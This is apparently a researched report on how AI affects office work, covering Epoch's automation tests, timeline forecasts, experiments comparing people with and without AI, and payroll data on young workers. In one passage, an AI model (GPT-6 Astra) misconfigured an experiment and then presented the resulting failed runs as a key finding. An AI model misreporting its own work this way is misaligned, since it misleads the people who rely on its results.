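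The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as automated only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. In the first results, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models automate substantially more. AI could therefore match professionals on GDPval's tasks while failing almost all of these projects. Its place on a ladder depends greatly on which tasks researchers choose.

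Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then expanded the experiment to 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

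In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 percentage points from one version of Claude to the next. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

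The contractor result is unusually relevant to the repaired argument because it compares AI with two levels of human performance on the same task. AI had reached a contractor's level but not an employee's, as the argument predicts. But this is one task at one organisation, and Epoch's employees are probably much more skilled than the average office worker, so AI could fall short of their standard without being worse than most people who do similar work.

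A score of 65% also does not mean that AI was two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work had an employee submitted it, so someone still has to find and fix the faults. That need can disappear suddenly when a model meets the whole standard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

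### Uneven abilities

Even the leading models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's capabilities index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a set of 206 professional tasks in fields including law, finance and chip design, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering.

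These differences offer workers little protection, because an employer can buy one company's model for programming and another's for mathematics. Weaknesses that all the leading models share matter more. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Mollick (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using the model before its launch. Mollick considers it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but with important gaps that are no longer simple errors. This comparison leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most of what many jobs involve.

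A system with this mixture of strengths has no single position on a ladder of human performers. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, a task many junior researchers would find difficult. But it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that a careful assistant might have spotted.

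This complicates the claim that AI overtakes weak performers first. An employer has a reason to keep people of modest ability if they can catch such mistakes, even when AI does most of the work better than they could. But if only experienced researchers can catch them, the employer needs experts to supervise AI and has less use for anyone else. Epoch's results don't show which case is more common, because Epoch compared AI with its own staff and contractors rather than with teams of weaker workers using AI.

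The price of AI also limits how far it climbs the ladder of skill. Kan and colleagues say many tasks already aren't worth the cost of Fable 5.2. Unless a cheaper model can do the work well enough, low pay may protect some office jobs for a while, as it may have protected waiters from earlier machines.

### Why the speed matters

If machines climb the office ladder at *v* levels a year, a person at level 4 becomes unable to compete (8 − 4)/*v* years before a person at level 8. The gap is one year if machines climb four levels a year, and 20 years, about half a working life, if they climb one level every five years. If machines stop for good at level 5, half of the invented workforce can still compete for office jobs and the other half never can again.

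The ladder-of-skill argument therefore predicts a lasting group below the hiring bar only if AI climbs slowly or stalls. If AI climbs quickly, nearly everyone else soon falls below the bar too, so the group doesn't stay a separate minority for long. Both outcomes are bad for weak office workers. In a slow climb, most people keep their jobs and the excluded minority may have little political power, whereas in a fast one most office workers lose their jobs at about the same time and share an interest in finding a solution.

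Employers' slowness to adopt AI complicates this. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk, divides technological change into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption and the reorganisation of work. The speaker expects the last stage to take decades and says it has not really begun even in software engineering. Amodei suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs will arrive in much less than five years, but he allows one to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs because some businesses are slow to adopt it.

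Slow adoption could keep people employed long after AI can do their jobs, but job losses would not necessarily move gradually from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. A firm that waits until AI reaches expert level can replace its weak and strong employees at the same time. Who loses a job first would then depend more on which firm they work for than on how good they are at the work.

### Forecasts of expert-level AI

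Forecasters define expert-level AI differently, so their dates are only roughly comparable. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%, although Anthropic was predicting it. On 4 September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was February 2033, as a reader noted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

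The AI Futures Project itself expects a much faster climb. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Progress was at first slower than that scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

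The group has nevertheless moved its forecasts earlier. One of its milestones is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

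The main new evidence Lifland and colleagues used was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then extended the trend using several methods, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

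The methods' agreement is not very reassuring, because several start from the same estimate of Anthropic's progress. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. One method relies on AI researchers' reports of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. They also published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. Still, AI has recently gone from weak to expert performance in mathematics within two years, so a similar improvement in much other office work is no longer far-fetched.

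If the November forecast is right, weaker office workers may lose their advantage over AI only a year or two before experts do. AI would also take over top scientific work before much care and manual work, as Karnofsky suggested. If the Metaculus median is more accurate, the gap could be long enough for many weaker office workers to spend years looking for jobs that their abler colleagues still have.

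Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow development because they think a superhuman AI researcher would be dangerous. If a long pause held machines partway up the office ladder, it would have the unintended effect of shutting weaker workers out of office jobs for as long as it lasted, though it would also give them more time to retrain. A technical stall could divide workers in the same way, especially if AI stopped just short of expert judgement and employers needed only their best people to supervise it.

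## Does AI help weaker workers or replace them?

Someone who cannot do a job unaided may be able to do it with AI, so AI assistance can lower the skill needed to get hired. But when AI does the work alone, employers no longer need less skilled workers to do it, and the skill needed to get hired rises. The same model can have either effect, depending on how good it is and how employers use it.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) mathematically models the difference between AI that can only give advice and AI that can work on its own. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the exceptions. AI that can only give advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, presumably because they can then solve more problems themselves. AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, because it competes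 with everyone else for the routine work. The model also implies that restricting AI to giving advice would protect weaker workers but reduce the economy's total output.

### The first experiments

The first large workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a business-software company. An early GPT model monitored their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% for the less skilled and less experienced. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

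Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Some of this improvement was learning. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still solved problems faster than they had before they got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool's suggestions spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT for the second (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Other professionals graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points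 on a seven-point scale, while people who had done well kept their high grades and finished sooner. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so being a good writer made much less difference.

An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group had a similar result. On tasks that AI was good at, performance improved by about 43% for the weaker consultants and 17% for the stronger ones, according to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). In trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it.

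These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. The workplace studies also included only people who already had the job. They found that AI can make weak employees better, but they couldn't test whether it helps people get hired who would otherwise be turned away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on whom the company hired, and they warned that firms might eventually develop AI that replaced the customer-support agents.

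### Newer models and agents

Cruces and colleagues compared people with different amounts of education, who often would not compete for the same jobs. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through online survey panels. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply explaining the cause and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

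Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap shrank to 0.139, a quarter of its original size. The less educated participants with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the more educated ones without it. An employer who required a degree for this kind of work could therefore have got better answers from high-school graduates with an AI assistant.

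That is strong evidence that AI can reduce the skill a task requires, but it doesn't cover the least skilled workers. Everyone in the less educated group had finished high school, and some had begun a degree. Cruces and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the assistant did well regardless of how much time and effort they put in. This suggests that AI was doing much of the work, so an employer might not need the high-school graduates.

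Immediately after the task, all participants answered questions about it without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant scored slightly higher (0.171 standard deviations) than those who had not, so using it had not stopped them from thinking about the problem. But they again scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used it. Only those who combined heavy use of AI with sustained effort did much better on these questions.

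Newer evidence from customer service resembles the earlier evidence. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but could disrupt the routines of the best agents. It found no fall in the number of customers who had to try again.

In some other settings, stronger people gained more from AI. Cruces and colleagues describe an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well improved and those that had been doing badly got worse. The more able debaters in a university debating competition also gained more. A customer-service agent can often send the suggested reply as it is, but an entrepreneur has to decide which of several plausible suggestions suits the business, so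 weak judgement may do more damage in open-ended work.

The evidence on programmers conflicts. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise code written by AI and applied it to millions of contributions to public projects. Among American developers, newcomers used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced. But a later version of the study, cited by Cruces and colleagues, found that productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers, with little evidence that those early in their careers benefited.

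*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared three generations of AI coding tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of code changes developers saved by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that complete tasks on their own brought it to 180%. Less active developers gained more, but this is only weak evidence that less skilled developers do, since a senior engineer who spends most of the week in meetings also writes little code.

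Experienced workers don't always benefit from AI. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers used early-2025 AI tools on their own long-established projects. They had expected to finish 20–24% sooner with the tools but took 19% longer. The trial was small and the tools are out of date, but the result suggests that AI had less to offer people who already knew their code very well.

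Coding agents may change who benefits from AI. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that had access to a coding agent with 8 that did not. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the agent increased the amount of code that teams added to their projects by 39%, and they did not have to undo significantly more of it. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had accepted more suggestions. LeadDev adds that experienced developers more often asked the agent to explain code or draw up a plan.

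Developers who accept more code aren't necessarily more productive, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. Autocomplete supplies the next line, which beginners often can't write themselves. An agent can write the whole program, so the developer's job becomes deciding what to ask for and whether the result is good enough. Cruces and colleagues also mention a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can change direction as AI improves. If that model is right, the early experiments are a poor guide to who will gain from later AI.

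### Automating easy or hard tasks

Most of these studies measure how well people do a task. Whether they can get a job also depends on which of its tasks remain after automation. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation can make a job either harder or easier to enter. Their model's two main assumptions are that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse, and that each worker must do all of the job's tasks that machines have not taken over.

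If machines take over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones. Pay rises, but fewer people are qualified. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do what is left, and competition from newcomers pushes pay down. For example, computers took over much of the work in two clerical occupations, with opposite results.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
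| Tasks that computers mainly took over | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder ones, such as working out prices |
| Tasks that mainly remained | Solving problems and resolving discrepancies | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 538,000 |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

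In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. By 2018, accounting clerks earned almost 50% more than inventory clerks, but the number of accounting clerks had fallen by about 500,000, while the number of inventory clerks had grown by 940,000.

Other changes also affected these jobs. Online shopping increased demand for people to handle stock, which alone should have raised their pay. Their pay fell instead, which suggests that the number of people able to do the work grew even faster. Accounting software may have let firms manage with fewer clerks, which Autor and Thompson accept as a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in employment. Clerks' average pay could also have risen partly because the weaker, worse-paid ones left.

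The pattern extends beyond clerks. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 American occupations four decades apart. They rated tasks as more expert when the descriptions used rarer, more specialised words. Their less technical account, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), reports that pay rose by 18% when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation. Employment tended to fall in occupations that came to require more expertise and to rise in those that came to require less.

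They also reject the idea that earlier machines climbed a ladder of skill. Early factories replaced tailors, clockmakers and other artisans who had spent decades learning their trades, and left people with simple, gruelling work. This is more evidence against the second premise of the ladder-of-skill argument. Inventory clerks are a counterexample to the idea that automation must make the remaining work harder to get.

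However, their model cannot show that everybody will find work, because it assumes that they will. In the model, anyone can do "generic" tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, and machines never take those tasks over, though real machines may. Amazon's computer systems made warehouse work easier to enter, but the company now hopes to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. Autor and Thompson expect the jobs that remain to become more technical, better paid and scarcer. And when a job becomes easier to enter, its pay may fall to the wage floor.

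The same reasoning implies that AI will affect people in the same occupation differently. Writing simple code is a minor chore for a senior software engineer but the most expert part of a junior engineer's job. When AI does it, the senior engineer's pay should rise. Autor and Thompson expect lower entry-level pay but possibly more entry-level jobs, because people who know what they want to build could enter the occupation without deep technical skill. Researchers can test this with payroll records of young workers.

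### Autor's case for wider access

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor argues that earlier computers caused job polarisation and that AI could reverse it. He says computers made information easy to get, which made doctors, lawyers and managers more valuable because they knew how to use it in decisions. He thinks AI could help more people make good decisions, so that a nurse could make some diagnoses that now require a doctor, and professional services would become cheaper.

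His main example, nurse practitioners, does not involve AI. They are registered nurses with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicine, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. Better electronic records helped, but the occupation exists mainly because nurses and doctors set up new training and certification from the 1960s onwards and got the law changed despite opposition from the American Medical Association. AI could make nurses capable of more tasks, but they would still need permission to do them.

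Autor does not expect AI to turn untrained people into experts. An amateur can follow a video on replacing a fuse box until the wiring differs from what the video shows. An untrained adult might insert a catheter with AI's help, but someone with medical judgement needs to be there in case something goes wrong. AI would therefore most help people who already have some training, such as nurses, rather than those at the bottom of the ladder. The Argentine experiment gives some reason to hope that AI can help people with less education too, at least in work where mistakes are less dangerous.

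Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, because birth rates have fallen so far. He also argues that AI need not make expertise worthless, since technology can create new kinds of expertise. Navigation apps destroyed the value of London cab drivers' knowledge of the streets, but radar and radio created the expertise of air traffic controllers, who could do little without them.

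Cab driving also shows how wider access to a job can be temporary. A navigation app lets newcomers find routes without spending years memorising streets, but a self-driving taxi needs no driver, experienced or not.

### A person with AI compared with AI alone

Autor and Thompson acknowledge this problem. For a short time, teams of people and computers played chess and Go better than either could alone. Then the computers improved so much that the human partners no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think the same may now be happening in customer service, where AI had helped beginners most.

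Most experiments compare a person using AI with a person working without it, so the problem is easy to miss. An employer deciding whether to hire someone also has to compare the person using AI with AI alone. In this invented example, the numbers are scores for work quality.

| | Without AI | With early AI | With later AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak worker | 40 | 65 | 86 |
| Strong worker | 70 | 80 | 92 |
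| AI alone | | 50 | 85 |

The later AI raises the weak worker's score by 46 points, compared with 25 for the early AI, and almost closes the gap with the strong worker. But the weak worker now adds only 1 point to what AI can do alone, down from 15. If that point is worth less than the wage floor, the worker is below the hiring bar. A narrower gap between workers can therefore be a sign that AI is making both of them unnecessary.

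Noy and Zhang's experiment came close to this in 2023. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Most of the others edited for two minutes or less, and those who edited longer did not get higher grades. People who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than its unedited output. So weaker writers caught up largely because nearly everyone was submitting ChatGPT's work. But the tasks were short and self-contained, and someone still had to decide that a press release was needed. Many real jobs also require knowledge of a particular firm and its customers, which ChatGPT did not have.

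*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) offers the broadest comparison, combining results from 420 papers on generative AI. People using AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, enough to raise an average person above about 70% of those working unaided. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

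Adding a person to AI therefore often made the result worse. The same three researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasizes that the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better to begin with. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

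In an experiment with radiologists, an AI's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors, yet giving doctors access to them did not improve their diagnoses. Doctors often overruled the AI when its predictions were confident and followed it when they were uncertain, even if their own judgement was better. Autor says the doctors did not know how to use the tool and concludes that they need training. A hospital might instead decide to let AI read some scans alone.

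The averages are only a rough guide, because results varied widely between experiments and fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included AI alone. Choosing the better of two scores after the fact also sets the standard slightly too high, because luck contributes to the higher score. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of that work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the experiments, so many of the models were weaker than current ones. The case for using AI alone has probably grown stronger since.

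People add more when they do something different from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too. The human part can matter a lot in software development, where people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

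Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by modeling software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If a stage gives equal weight to incoming code, *A*, and human effort, *H*, its output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). When both start at 1, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only about 26% unless people also did more reviewing.

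A bottleneck like this keeps people valuable, but not necessarily weaker workers, because checking code for hidden faults usually takes more experience than writing a first draft. The bottleneck will also ease if AI writes code that needs less checking or gets good enough to check the code itself.

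## Are entry-level office jobs disappearing?

In a large set of American payroll records, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen a lot since late 2022, while for a time their pay rose somewhat faster than that of older developers. This is nearly the opposite of what Autor and Thompson expected, which was that AI would lower the pay of junior software engineers but possibly create more jobs for them. Young workers have also lost ground in customer service and many other occupations highly exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

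### Payroll records to June 2026

The records come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first used them to look for effects of AI. They revised the study a year later with data up to June 2026. Their main sample consists of firms that used ADP every month from January 2021, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

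They took each employee's occupation from the job title, ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure scores, and divided them into five groups. They then counted how many people of each age worked in each group every month. Their starting point was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% from then until June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

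This happened because hiring slowed more for young people in exposed occupations, not because employers dismissed them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work on tasks with it. Where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. This difference was smaller among older workers. Working with Claude was not associated with falling employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

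### What a relative gap means

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise these figures by saying that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. This does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 young people worked in exposed jobs in 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed jobs. The first row of the table roughly matches what happened, and the other rows are invented.

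| | Exposed jobs in 2026 | Less exposed jobs in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs shrink, others grow | 890 | 1,100 | 19% |
| Exposed jobs hold steady, others boom | 1,000 | 1,235 | 19% |
| Both shrink | 729 | 900 | 19% |

In the first row, exposed jobs are 210, or 19%, short of the 1,100 they would have reached by keeping pace. The same gap can appear when no exposed job has disappeared, or when young people are losing work everywhere.

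A relative gap can also count the same person twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 1,000 people, but 100 would-be office workers take warehouse jobs instead. Exposed employment is then 900 and less exposed employment is 1,100, a gap of 18%, although everybody has a job. This matters for the ladder-of-skill argument, which is about people who can find no work at all. Some young people may have made this kind of switch, but not enough to make up for the whole loss. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while every older age group grew.

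### Education, sampling and method

The result depends heavily on whether one adjusts for education. Without adjustment, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference fell to 9 points. In a second sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

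The paper gives two possible readings. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is the better one. Or education may be why AI affects these jobs, because AI is good at the formal, written knowledge that colleges teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect. The data can hardly settle this, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

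The gap is also much larger in the ADP sample than in a national government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most and least exposed fifths differed by about 13 points in the ADP data and 2 in the survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. But the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with differences of 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey accounts for some of this. The gap therefore looks real in private-sector offices, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole economy.

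The estimates also depend on the method. Earlier versions of the study emphasised comparisons between occupations within the same firm, which gave declines of 13% and then 16%. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing, those comparisons still showed declines, but the results varied more with the details of the calculation. They now emphasise the simple comparison, which gave a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) stress that these patterns are descriptive and cannot show how much of the gap AI caused.

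### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

A comparison of occupations cannot show whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors are the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked at firms directly, using the online résumés of about 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms in the data and had about 16% of the jobs.

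Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. As in the ADP records, the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring, and junior employees at the adopters became less likely to leave. The adopters also began removing tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

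The decline started early in 2023, when language models were still poor at most office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut back because of what they expected AI to do soon. It is easier not to hire a trainee than to dismiss one two years later. If the firms expected too much, the decline may be temporary.

Danish evidence points the other way. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared almost exactly like similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2%. Most workers who saved time with chatbots spent it on other tasks.

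Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which is hard to explain if AI was replacing junior workers.

The researchers may disagree partly because they define adoption differently. Letting staff use a chatbot changes a firm much less than hiring someone to rebuild its work around AI. A comparison between firms would also miss any effect shared by adopters and non-adopters, for example if employers everywhere postponed hiring because they had read about AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, before most offices had AI agents that could finish a task alone, so they provide little evidence about 2026.

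Junior hiring has fallen in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in these countries. By 2025 the junior share of new hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four, and the number of entry-level hires had fallen by 14% to 29%, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Schindler attribute this mainly to remote work. They also describe a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI cut jobs, mostly junior ones.

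### Recent graduates in summer 2026

If offices have stopped hiring beginners, more graduates should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the monthly government survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer students and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree.

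They concentrated on June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first summer in which enough employers used AI for its effect to be visible. Ignoring the season would be misleading. In FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the rate for graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.8% in May to 8.9% in June, then fell to 7.8% in August.

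The unemployment rate for young graduates did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

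This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects but weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because much of the gap in the payroll records had already opened during the summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison. The survey also includes few young graduates each month, so it could miss a modest change.

### How all of this can be true

The studies measure different things at different times.

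| Study | What it measures | Latest data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Number of people employed, by age and occupation | June 2026 | 19% gap at ages 22–25 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, US | Junior employment at firms that adopt AI | March 2025 | About 9% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Pay and hours of chatbot users | December 2024 | No average effect above 2% |
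| Lambert and Schindler, four countries | Junior share of new hires | 2025 | Down 8–11 points since 2019 |
| Fairlie and Wu, US | Unemployment of recent graduates | August 2026 | No significant rise |

Suppose 100 graduates would normally become analysts, but firms now hire only 81. Of the other 19, ten take jobs in shops and hotels, six go back to university and three keep looking. The number of young analysts is 19% lower, but the unemployment rate among these graduates is only about 3% (3 of 94). The six students are not counted in the labour force, and the ten in shops and hotels count as employed, even though they may be badly disappointed.

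Pay can also stay the same while jobs disappear. Employers rarely cut salary scales, and an employer that needs fewer beginners can advertise fewer jobs at the same salary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, but they could not observe bonuses or shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. But Lambert and Schindler mention another study that found starting wages for junior positions were about 6% lower at exposed firms.

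Researchers also get different results when they count workers of all ages. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists several studies that found no relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, and one that found exposed sectors growing faster. People aged 22 to 25 held only about 7% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and a little over half of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI had caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would equal slightly less than 1% of employment at these firms.

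### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make firms hire less, which hurts newcomers first. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity reduces the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how jobs responded to rates before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods. Hosseini and Lichtinger separately found that junior workers at AI-adopting firms were no more sensitive to unexpected rate changes than those at other firms.

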